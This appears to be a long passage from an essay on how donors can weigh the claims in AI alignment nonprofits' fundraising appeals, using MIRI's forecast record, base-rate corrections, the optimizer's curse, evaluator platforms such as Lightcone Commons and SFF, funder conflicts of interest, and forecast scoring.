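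Missing appeals can distort a success rate even more. Suppose ten groups ask for money to solve a problem. Three years later, three have succeeded, three are still trying, and four have closed or moved to other work. Someone who reads only that year's appeals finds six groups, half of them successful, but the true success rate is 30%. A donor can avoid this mistake by starting from a list of everyone who appealed at the beginning and finding out what happened to each. A single organisation's record of appeals can have a similar gap, as MIRI's does for 2020.

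The charity evaluator GiveWell explained how to set the weight in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), using a derivation by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. If both the true results and the errors follow a bell curve, then:

k = s² / (s² + e²)

In this formula, s is how much true results vary between comparable groups, and e is how far a claim typically is from the true result after the donor has removed the bias. If groups' results vary by 3 papers and claims are off by 3, k is 0.5. If claims are off by 6, k is 0.2, and if they are off by 1, k is 0.9.

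GiveWell's everyday example is BeerAdvocate, a review site that scored every beer as if it already had ten average reviews of 3.66 stars. One five-star review raises a beer's score only to 3.78, but a hundred raise it to 4.88. The site gave no formal reason for choosing ten. GiveWell recalled that the rankings changed dramatically when the site lowered the number, and a donor's choice of k can matter just as much.

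### How much weight did MIRI's forecasts earn?

A donor can estimate k for one alignment group, MIRI, from its 20 scored forecasts. The forecasts had no average bias, so they needed no cut on average. The average result was 2.4 on the five-point scale. The line that best fits the 20 pairs of forecasts and results has a slope of about 0.4, which is the value of k that would have worked best. A donor using it would have read a forecast of 5 as 3.4 and a forecast of 1 as 1.9.

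That estimate is very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from slightly below zero to about 1. It depends almost entirely on one pair, the 5 for logical uncertainty in 2016. Without that pair, k falls to about 0.05, and donors would have done nearly as well by ignoring the forecasts and expecting an average year.

### Claims made in words

Most research claims in an appeal have no number to put into the formula. A donor can instead estimate a claim's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the claim appears in appeals for projects that will succeed as in appeals for projects that will fail. Nobody has measured these ratios for alignment appeals, so the inputs in this example are invented.

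Suppose 30% of research projects succeed, and the sentence "We expect exciting results soon" appears in the appeals for 90% of the projects that will succeed and 75% of those that will fail. Out of 200 projects, 60 will succeed, and the appeals for 54 of these will include the sentence. The other 140 will fail, and the appeals for 105 of these will include it too. Of the 159 projects whose appeals include the sentence, 54 will succeed, so reading it should raise a donor's estimate of the chance of success from 30% to only 34%.

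Now suppose that 20% of the projects that will succeed and 60% of those that will fail admit that progress was "slower than expected". That is 12 successes and 84 failures, so the chance of success for a project that admits this falls to 12.5%.

| Statement | Projects that will succeed | Projects that will fail | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None read yet | – | – | – | 30% |
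| "We expect exciting results soon" | 90% make it | 75% make it | 1.2 | 34% |
| "Slower than expected" | 20% make it | 60% make it | 0.33 | 12.5% |

Donors can usually learn more from an organisation's admission of a problem than from its praise of its own work. Hopeful sentences are easy to write, so nearly every project includes one. Admitting a problem may reduce donations, so an organisation has little reason to do it unless something has gone wrong.

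A claim's value as evidence depends on how likely successful projects are to make it relative to failing ones, not on how gloomy it sounds. Any project could say "research is hard", so that admission should barely change a donor's estimate. Good news can be very informative if a failing project could not report it. If 40% of the projects that will succeed could point to an important result that outsiders had checked, compared with 5% of the others, such a result would raise a donor's estimate of the chance of success from 30% to 77%.

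### MIRI's appeal as a donor could read it in 2019

MIRI's December 2019 appeal contained both kinds of statement. Soares had said only "reasonably soon", so a donor needed to decide what counted as success, and by when, before using the ratios. One reasonable choice would be exciting results on a central alignment problem within two years.

If the two statements are independent evidence, a donor can multiply their ratios to get 0.4, which lowers a 30% chance to 15%, a 50% chance to 29%, and a 10% chance to 4%. The appeal should therefore have made a donor less hopeful about early results whatever their base rate, but the final estimate depends heavily on that base rate.

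There were good reasons in 2019 to apply a smaller discount. MIRI had repeatedly published its own missed forecasts, so it would probably admit a slow year more readily than most groups, even on a project that was going to succeed. Soares also pointed out that slow years are normal in this kind of research. If MIRI would admit a slow year on 50% of the projects that will succeed and 80% of those that won't, the two statements together lower the chance of success only from 30% to 24%. The appeal as a whole was also less confident than its most hopeful sentences, since MIRI called it "likely but far from guaranteed" that things would go well over the next few years.

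A donor could also treat the admission as evidence that Soares's forecasts were biased, instead of as a sign that the project was in trouble. Giving it full weight for both purposes would count it twice.

The appeal's other claims needed much less correction. Since MIRI had nearly met its previous hiring goal, a donor could reasonably have expected it to hire eight or nine of the ten new research staff it wanted. A donor could also have accepted, almost as stated, MIRI's estimate that raising $1 million would leave it with 15 to 18 months of reserves, counting the grants it was very likely to receive.

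The probability of a breakthrough didn't settle whether to give. A donor who thought a breakthrough would be enormously valuable might have donated at a 15% chance of one, and a donor with a strong alternative might have declined at 24%.

### Where does the base rate come from?

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) describes reference-class forecasting. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution. Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, contrasts this "outside view" with the "inside view" that leads to the planning fallacy.

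Daniel Kahneman, who helped name the planning fallacy, saw it in a project of his own. He was part of a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, which estimated that it needed another 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken from the same stage, the team's curriculum expert realised that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

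The expert had known all this when he made his first, optimistic estimate, but he hadn't thought to use it. His answer also shows why missing projects matter, since someone who studied only finished curricula would have learned to expect a delay of seven to ten years, but not the 40% chance of ending up with nothing.

Simple questions can help people take the outside view. In one experiment, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and that group's ratings were 20% lower, though still overconfident.

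A reference class is much harder to find for alignment research. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, suggest that 20 to 30 past projects are usually enough to start with. Few alignment groups have published forecasts and graded them, so a donor may struggle to find even ten. The donor must also decide which projects are similar. MIRI's 2017 research directions could be grouped with mathematical research programmes, software projects at young companies, or other attempts to find an alternative to mainstream machine learning, and each class would probably give a different base rate. GiveWell had the same difficulty with a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. It could compare the charity with other deworming charities, health charities, or charities in general.

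Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them, such as a city's first tram. He concedes that a reference class is harder to find when the technology itself is new. The 2017 research directions involved new technology, unlike most construction projects.

A former GiveWell analyst objects more broadly in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that donors rarely have the data these corrections need, and that filling the gaps with guesses makes intuition look like calculation. The analyst's example is someone who first gives a future technology a 1 in 10,000 chance, then changes this to 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. The analyst would rather compare several ways of looking at a problem and favour projects whose results donors can observe.

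This is a serious objection to any precise discount for research claims. GiveWell thought donors could rarely make such corrections well with a formal calculation. The objection is weaker for budgets and delivery dates, because past figures often exist. Even without good data, a donor can use the formula to see which facts are missing. The donor can also try a low and a high base rate, and if both lead to the same decision, the exact number doesn't matter.

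### What governments add to project budgets

Governments have turned this method into official rules. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to judging spending proposals, requires officials to raise estimates of cost and duration and to lower estimates of benefits. They should base the size of each change on their own organisation's past forecast errors. If they have no record of those errors, they can use generic percentages.

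The UK's transport department adopted a version of this in 2004, using percentages that Flyvbjerg helped produce. He had found that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The amount that planners must add, known as an uplift, depends on how much risk they will accept:

| Type of project | For a 50% chance of staying within budget | For an 80% chance |
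|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

Flyvbjerg recommends the lower uplift for a funder with many projects, because savings on one can pay for an overrun on another. A funder with a single project and no spare money needs the higher uplift. Similarly, a foundation with thirty grants can plan on the typical error, but a donor who wants to keep one small organisation open until a particular date should allow for a worse error.

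Officials should reduce an uplift when they remove a risk that it covered. In a worked example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million construction project starts with an uplift of 66%, or £66 million. Its planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. The uplift falls to £36 million, and the budget falls from £166 million to £146 million. A donor could adjust the timeline in an appeal the same way. If late hiring usually accounts for two months of a six-month delay, and a group has already hired everyone it needs, the donor should add only four months to the group's projected timeline.

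People may wrongly reduce the uplift because they feel well prepared. In 2005 the promoters of Edinburgh's tram cut theirs from 44% to 24%, citing progress in managing all 237 risks they had identified. A year later they dropped it and relied on a risk allowance of 12%, which they believed gave them 90% certainty. The tram went over budget by 52% after inflation. The promoters had also classed it as standard civil engineering, a category whose official data came from only three road projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier concluded that planners should lower an uplift only on objective evidence. Flyvbjerg helped introduce the method, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the promoters' confidence clearly had little to do with results. An alignment group that says it has "learned from past delays" gives donors the same kind of reassurance.

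An organisation's own record can also mislead if it is short. By December 2019, donors could see that MIRI had exceeded its budget by an average of about 30% over two years. Adding 30% to its $6.8 million budget for 2020 would have given about $8.8 million. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million, so the correction would have more than doubled the error. Two past forecasts are a noisy guide and justify only a partial correction.

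Uplifts can create a problem because people tend to spend a reserve once they have it. Flyvbjerg therefore wants uplifts paired with tight contracts and cost control. A donor who expects a project to cost 30% more than its budget should not necessarily give the extra 30% at the start.

### Why the most attractive appeal tends to disappoint

A donor who compares many appeals will tend to choose one that looks better than it is, even if no organisation exaggerates. Every assessment contains some error, and an appeal is more likely to rank first if the error is in its favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect, which resembles the winner's curse in auctions.

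Suppose three research groups all deserve a score of 40 out of 100. A donor's assessments of them are unbiased but have a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds fall within 10 points of the truth. The highest of the three assessments will average 48.5, so a donor who picks the top-scoring group should expect it to fall 8.5 points short of its assessment. With 30 equally good groups, the highest assessment would average about 60.

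The effect shrinks when one group really is much better than the others. If the true scores are 30, 40 and 50, the donor picks the best group 73% of the time and is disappointed by an average of 5.4 points. If they are 20, 40 and 60, these figures are 92% and 2.1 points. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) more than doubled Smith and Winkler's original figure for the average disappointment in the 30, 40 and 50 case, after a reader found an error in their simulation.

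Their remedy is to move every estimate toward a base rate before choosing, as the formula does. If the donor has chosen m and k well, the appeal they pick will on average be as good as they expected, so they don't need to lower its estimate again because it ranked first. This matters most for donors who look through many appeals and fund only the most exciting one.

### Does a discount change the decision?

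Taking 20% off every claim doesn't change which claim is the largest, so a donor who has already decided to fund one of two alignment groups would choose the same one either way. The discount matters only if the donor has another option it doesn't apply to, such as a charity with measured results or keeping the money for next year.

Giving claims different weights can change which group ranks higher. Suppose the base rate is 30 and two groups make unbiased claims. One claims 80 on thin evidence, which gets a weight of 0.2, so the donor's estimate is 40. The other claims 60 on much better evidence, which gets a weight of 0.7, so the estimate is 51. GiveWell compares this with choosing between a new restaurant that averages five stars from three reviews and an older one that averages 4.75 from 200.

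If some assessments are much less reliable than others, choosing the highest can predictably lead to the wrong option. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cited research by Denrell and Liu on this problem, and worried that it could arise when donors compare AI safety research with cash transfers to poor people, where the short-term benefits are far better known. In a later post, GiveWell suggested checking whether each option's estimated impact meets a minimum standard, then choosing mainly by the strength of the evidence.

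### Does it punish honest organisations?

A uniform discount penalises organisations that don't inflate their claims, because donors discount those claims too. Donors can avoid this by basing each organisation's discount on its own average bias once it has a long enough record, but a new organisation has no record.

Taking every claim literally is no fairer. GiveWell points out that a charity can then disclose nothing about its own work and rely on a high theoretical estimate for that type of work. A charity that publishes its actual, less impressive results would lose donations to the one that discloses nothing.

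Candour about slow progress doesn't make donors more pessimistic overall, even though an admission lowered the estimated chance of success from 30% to 12.5% in the invented example. Donors who know that a group admits slow progress at the example's rates should also raise their estimate to 46% when it makes no such admission. The group makes the admission in 48% of cases, so donors' estimates still average 30%. Candour also helps donors tell good years from bad ones. If a less candid group admits problems half as often, its silence raises the estimate only to 36%.

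This may not help a candid group much in a bad year, when it still has salaries to pay. The benefit also depends on donors remembering how the group behaved in earlier years. Flyvbjerg describes a similar problem among cities competing for transport money, where a city that is the only one to correct its forecasts will lose to the others.

### Correcting the same error twice

An organisation may have lowered its forecast before publishing it. If a group plans to write ten papers but tells donors to expect seven because of earlier delays, a donor who cuts this by another 30% will expect about five. The group would have been better off publishing its first plan. Before applying a discount, a donor should find out whether the figure already allows for delay.

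Donors can discount a claim twice for the same bias. If they subtract the usual bias from a claim, move the result toward a base rate, and then take off a little more because appeals are "always too rosy", the last step repeats the first. The first two steps also give the wrong result if donors measured the usual bias only among the most attractive appeals, because some of that bias comes from how they chose the appeals.

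### Backing long shots

Some donors mainly want to increase the chance of a very large success. If they compare only averages, they can miss the most important difference between two groups. Suppose a donor's best estimate is 50 for one group and 40 for another, and only a result above 80 would really matter. The donor is quite sure about the first group, with a standard deviation of 5, and very unsure about the second, with a standard deviation of 25. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the first group has almost no chance of exceeding 80, while the second has about a 5% chance.

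This is not a reason to favour groups that publish little. A donor who knows little about a group has reason to think it might be exceptionally successful only if comparable groups sometimes are.

It often helps to work out how wrong a claim would have to be to change the decision, a threshold the Green Book calls a switching value. Suppose one project reliably does 10 units of good, and another claims a 10% chance of doing 1,000. The second project is the better choice on average as long as its chance of success is above 1%, so a donor could cut the claimed chance by 80% and still fund it.

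A group can abuse the same calculation by claiming a benefit large enough to win any comparison. GiveWell answers that the possible error usually grows with the claim. Suppose comparable projects average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of X has a typical error of X. The corrected estimate is then X / (X² + 1). A claim of 1 becomes 0.5, while a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1 because its larger error gives it much less weight.

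That result relies on a bell curve, which assumes that extreme successes almost never happen. It may be too harsh for research, where a few discoveries can account for most of the value. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. A donor backing long shots should therefore estimate separately how likely a large success is and how large it would be, and question both estimates.

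### A treatment for each kind of claim

The table applies these corrections to the claims that donors are most likely to meet.

| Kind of claim | Where to find a base rate | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Not needed to confirm that they exist | Accept the count, judge the importance separately, and assume that projects left out went no better than the weakest one mentioned |
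| Reserves and runway | Accounts and current monthly costs | Accept nearly as stated, then ask what other funders are likely to give |
| Next year's budget | The organisation's past budgets and spending | Add its average overrun, but only part of it if the record covers a few years |
| Hiring goal | Its previous goals and results | Expect a similar shortfall, and consider whether the work itself might change |
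| Launch or publication date | Similar projects, including those that never finished | Add the usual delay, and keep a separate chance that nothing appears |
| Research forecast with a number and a date | Past scores, or comparable research programmes | Use the full formula, with a low weight unless the forecaster has a good record |
| "Exciting results soon" | Comparable research programmes | Change the estimate very little |
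| Admission of slow progress or failure | The same research programmes | Lower the estimate for the project, trust the writer's other statements more, and count the admission only once |
| Chance of a major breakthrough | How often comparable programmes have produced one | Discount the chance and the size of the success separately, then compare the result with the switching value |
| Danger from AI as a whole | No useful base rate | Form a view from other sources, and do not treat the claim as evidence that this organisation's work will succeed |

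## Who can check an appeal, and how can an organisation earn belief?

Few donors have time to collect an organisation's old forecasts and find a suitable base rate, so many rely on someone who has already done some of this work. That person is most useful if they have access to information donors lack and will publish a bad verdict as readily as a good one. Open Philanthropy met both conditions in its 2016 review of MIRI, but funders rarely publish such reviews.

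### Critics who publish their reasons

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published a long critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and advised against donating to it. He posted the critique on LessWrong, where many of the institute's supporters would read it. Karnofsky thought people might build AI as a tool that answers questions, instead of an agent that acts on its own, and that the institute had not dealt with this possibility. He also criticised the institute for having few endorsements from impressive outsiders and for passing up chances to prove itself on projects that other people could judge.

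Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, replied that most of the objections were either correct, especially those about its past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. Yudkowsky replied separately about tools and agents. The critique was an effective check because Karnofsky didn't need the institute's goodwill and made specific charges where its donors could read them. But he wrote it only once, so it was little help to someone deciding whether to give in 2017.

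Ben Hoskin, who runs a hedge fund and writes as Larks, did this kind of check every year from 2016 to 2021. Hoskin read the year's papers on AI risk and compared each organisation's output with its budget, much as a stock analyst assesses a company. In the review of 2017, Hoskin judged that several of MIRI's papers mainly explained earlier results more clearly. MIRI counted some results posted on its online research forum among its main achievements, but Hoskin considered them work in progress and gave no credit for them until MIRI wrote them up. By that standard, 2017 was a weaker year for MIRI than 2016. MIRI's own grades, which included unwritten results, also fell, from an average of 3.0 to 2.4.

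MIRI then made secrecy its default. Hoskin had donated to MIRI for years but declined to in 2018 because of the lack of disclosure, in effect giving unpublished work no credit. That is too harsh if the private research is good, but a reviewer who accepts private results on trust only repeats the organisation's own opinion of them.

Hoskin also mostly left out outreach and policy work, because it is hard to tell who deserves the credit, so the same method would miss most of what MIRI does now. The 2017 review omitted Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at the institute's request. The reviews may still have changed what organisations published. Hoskin had criticised a Cambridge research centre for putting no research online in several years, and by the next review the centre had a page listing some.

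### Panels and guides

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) pays more attention to how applicants compare with each other. In 2025 twelve recommenders advised its funder Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do at an organisation, given how much money the organisation already has. Software then simulates where the money would go. The recommenders discuss the result, vote on what to discuss next, and revise their estimates until the final meeting. In an earlier round, SFF said, funders chose how much to trust each recommender and could adjust the final amounts.

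Stock phrases are less useful when a recommender compares applicants. If forty groups all expect exciting results soon, a recommender who has to rank them will look for something else to tell them apart. A donor who reads a single appeal in December can't make that comparison, so they don't have the same protection against stock phrases.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, has been an SFF recommender several times. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) turns his findings from two rounds into a public guide for donors. He warns at the start that, although he spent well over the required hours in both rounds, he could not investigate every promising application seriously and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. He advises people making large gifts to do their own research, but says those making small gifts shouldn't hold back because they haven't done any.

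Zvi also left out groups that seemed a poor use of extra money, without naming them. Readers therefore see mostly favourable opinions and can't learn much from a group's absence, because the group might be weak, Zvi might never have looked at it, or he might have removed it at its own request.

### How Lightcone Commons works

Lightcone Infrastructure launched a larger platform for donors in 2026. Habryka (2026) argued in *Lightcone Commons* that applicants are "incentivized to pitch themselves aggressively", which often turns evaluation into a contest between applicants and the people judging them. To address this, the platform recruits people with good track records, pays them to judge applications, and lets funders decide whose judgement to follow. It is open to people who give at least $100,000 a year.

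Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can rank projects too, or rank the evaluators. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if a funder with $3 million would give a project up to $100,000 and a funder with $1 million would give it up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 three to one. The second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total.

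This could reduce the need for desperate appeals. Lightcone Commons points out that every donor to a nonprofit would like to give last, after others have covered as much as possible. Some readers of the Center for AI Policy's appeal hesitated because they didn't know whether anyone else would give. On the platform, they could have seen what others planned before committing any money.

Funders can also read every application and almost all the evaluations before they commit, and can watch recorded debates between evaluators. Evaluators' rankings are visible to all funders and other evaluators by default, though evaluators can restrict who reads their written reasons. Applicants and the small donors whom most appeals address cannot read them. Habryka recommends about 10 hours of reading for funders who don't already trust an evaluator, and about 50 for those who want to choose projects directly.

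Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them. The percentage is the same for every project, so it gives them no reason to favour one applicant over another. But they earn more by winning funders' trust, which they can do without being right. An evaluator who attracts $2 million earns $40,000 long before anyone knows how the projects turn out. One who persuades funders that few applicants deserve money earns less. Evaluators therefore have some of the same incentives as the people they judge, although funders can stop following those whose choices disappoint.

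Lightcone Commons has published the results of its first round of grants. The grants show what the evaluators and funders preferred in autumn 2026. It will take several years to learn whether they chose well. Outsiders could judge this better if the platform also published the rankings and reasons behind its choices.

### An operator with appeals of its own

Lightcone raises money through yearly appeals, so it now helps direct donations from people it may also ask for money. The platform charges a 3% fee on top of the evaluators' 2%. If it distributes $20 million every three months, as Habryka hopes, the 3% fee would bring in $2.4 million a year before costs, slightly more than the $2 million minimum that Lightcone sought from donors for 2026. That income could reduce Lightcone's reliance on its own appeals while making it depend more on keeping large funders happy.

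Habryka selects most of the evaluators and is one himself. Lightcone staff also rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. One reader asked whether these ratings would steer money toward the staff's own preferences.

Evaluators on the platform may recommend any organisation. This protects unpopular projects, since nobody can veto them, but it also lets evaluators recommend their own employers or friends. Funders are the main safeguard, because they can ignore any evaluator, bring in their own, or leave. Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thinks people could game the system somewhat, but only in ways that others would notice. Zvi is also one of the paid evaluators, and the people best placed to notice are those already on the platform. A rule against recommending one's own employer would remove the most obvious conflict of interest with few drawbacks.

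### Judges who know the applicants

Lightcone chose evaluators for an earlier fund partly because they knew applicants or people who could vouch for applicants, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. This makes sense because someone who has worked with an applicant may know that they finish what they start, which no application can prove. But that person may also be a friend, and will probably hear more from people who like the applicant than from people who left on bad terms.

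Sometimes the people who evaluate grant applications also run organisations that apply. Two of the SFF's main recommenders in 2025 were Soares, MIRI's president, and Malo Bourgon, its chief executive. The SFF offered to match donations to MIRI that year. This does not mean that either man helped decide MIRI's grant, but a donor should not treat the match as an endorsement from people unconnected to MIRI.

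Evaluators without such ties still get most of their information from applicants. They can check a budget against accounts or read a published paper, but they usually learn about unfinished work from the people doing it. They also have limited time. The blog Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications to its grants programme in 2025. According to its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), it turned down some of the others because it could not evaluate them deeply enough or had complicated conflicts of interest. A rejection from a careful funder can therefore be very weak evidence about the applicant.

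Approval from several evaluators can also mean less than it seems. Zvi and Soares have both advised the SFF and both evaluate for Lightcone Commons, and Zvi based a guide largely on his SFF work. Several endorsements count as only one if they all come from the same person's opinion, and the same is true of the eight refusals that the Center for AI Policy received.

### Dependence on the same money

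The evaluators also share funders. Habryka expected these contributions to the first round:

| Funder | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave another $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $5 million in total |
| Long Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| ARM Fund | About $2 million |
| Two other named donors | About $0.3 million in total |

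Tallinn and Moskovitz account for about 62% of the total. Tallinn is also the main funder of the SFF, and Moskovitz is the main funder of Coefficient Giving. An organisation that offended both would have few large donors left to ask, and an evaluator who lost the trust of both would have much less money to direct.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, made a stronger charge in its newsletter. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) argued that the leaders of the AI company Anthropic are roughly the only funders of AI safety work, and that this deters people in the field from criticising the company. If so, an alignment group might leave an awkward finding about Anthropic out of its appeal, and an evaluator might hesitate to recommend the company's critics.

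The first half of the charge is overstated, since none of the named funders in the table leads Anthropic, although two donors are anonymous. A weaker version fits the facts better, because Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic and Moskovitz's foundation holds a stake that could be worth more than $7 billion, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Both men had already made fortunes elsewhere, so their giving does not depend entirely on the company.

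Alignment nonprofits will probably come to depend more on money from AI companies' founders and employees. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of its November stock listing, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) also tied the field's next wave of funding to AI companies' stock listings. Small nonprofits writing appeals in December 2026 therefore already have a reason to think about what these future donors would like to read.

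In September, a blogger had made a related charge, that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models, depended on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. These replies address personal profit and the route the money took, but not whether grantees fear offending a donor. Responding to its critics in general, Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it wants AI companies to compete on safety and remains true to its vision, which does not address the funding either.

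More than 1,000 people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, which accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors and the public. Soares signed it in the same year that Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million, which is good evidence that a gift from an Anthropic shareholder does not always stop the recipient from criticising the company. But MIRI had about three years of reserves by then, and a group with five weeks of money would be taking a much bigger risk by signing. The list of signatories also cannot show how many people kept quiet to protect their funding.

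### Forecasts that readers can score

An organisation can make itself easier to check, without waiting for an evaluator, by stating in its appeal what it expects to achieve, by when and with what probability. For example, it might give a 60% chance of publishing a certain result by 30 September. Readers can then score the forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0 and a lower score is better.

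This rule penalises exaggeration on average. Suppose a group correctly believes that each of its projects has a 60% chance of success. If it says 60%, it scores 0.16 for each success and 0.36 for each failure, an average of 0.24. If it says 90% to impress donors, it scores 0.01 for each success but 0.81 for each failure, an average of 0.33.

Luck can hide exaggeration for years. The exaggerating group gets the better score whenever more than three-quarters of its projects succeed. That happens about 17% of the time with ten projects and 4% with thirty. A small nonprofit that makes five forecasts a year would need six years to make thirty. It can build a record faster by forecasting smaller steps, such as whether a first experiment will work by March.

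A group can also score well by making only easy forecasts, such as a 99% chance of sending out four newsletters. These are accurate but useless, so the forecasts should cover the results that the appeal gives as reasons to donate.

The next appeal should then repeat each forecast word for word beside its result, including forecasts for projects that the organisation has dropped. Lightcone did something close to this for Lighthaven's finances in its 2024 appeal. The results should be in the appeal because many donors never read the annual review, which may also come out too late to help them. If an organisation promised last December to report its results and they are missing this December, donors can reasonably assume that the news is bad.

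An outside grader would make the results more believable and catch simple errors, such as the 2016 forecast that MIRI later listed as a 3 instead of a 5. The grader could also assess secret work. MIRI let Open Philanthropy assess logical induction before it was public, and it could have asked a trusted outsider to grade its private 2017 research directions each year and publish only the score. Ideally, the organisation and the grader would agree on what counts as success before the work begins, and a funder would pay the grader, because a grader who depends on the organisation for next year's fee has an obvious reason to be lenient.

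### When a list of mistakes helps to sell

Admitting mistakes takes less work than running a forecasting system, and some organisations do it in the appeal itself. Balsa Research, a small nonprofit, wants to reform the Jones Act, a US law that reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels. Its founder, Zvi (2026), published its fundraising letter in December. In the letter, Jennifer Chen, who runs Balsa, wrote that it had spent around $60,000 on two teams of academic researchers and that neither had produced meaningful results so far. She said Balsa had overrated peer-reviewed papers and underestimated how hard it would be to find interested scholars.

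This is a real admission, because the money equalled about seven months of Balsa's usual income (it typically raises about $100,000 a year) and donors would have had trouble discovering the failure themselves. Chen gave the amount, explained what went wrong and described what Balsa had changed. She added that results might still come, but gave no date after which Balsa would write the money off.

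The second mistake the letter lists, not hiring someone in Washington sooner, is closer to a boast, since Balsa made the hire in May 2026 and Chen wrote that it brought results much faster than expected. Both mistakes also support the letter's request for $650,000, much of which would pay for more staff. If outside academics failed to deliver and the first policy analyst was a success, it seems to follow that donors should pay for more analysts. Chen may well be right, and an organisation that learns from its mistakes will naturally ask for money to act on the lesson. But an organisation that had searched its history for failures that make its new plan look wise could tell the same two stories.

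So a mistakes section can help raise money even when every entry is true, because it makes the writer seem honest and may lead readers to trust the hopeful parts more than they should. An entry deserves more credit if it weakens the case for the current funding request. For example, if Chen had reported that the new analyst's work had so far changed no votes in Congress, that would have been harder to explain as salesmanship.

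An organisation can remove most of this suspicion by no longer choosing which failures to disclose. It could promise to report every project that cost more than a fixed amount, say $25,000, and missed its stated goal. Such a rule would probably have required Balsa to report its two research teams, whether or not they suited that year's appeal, but not the late hire.
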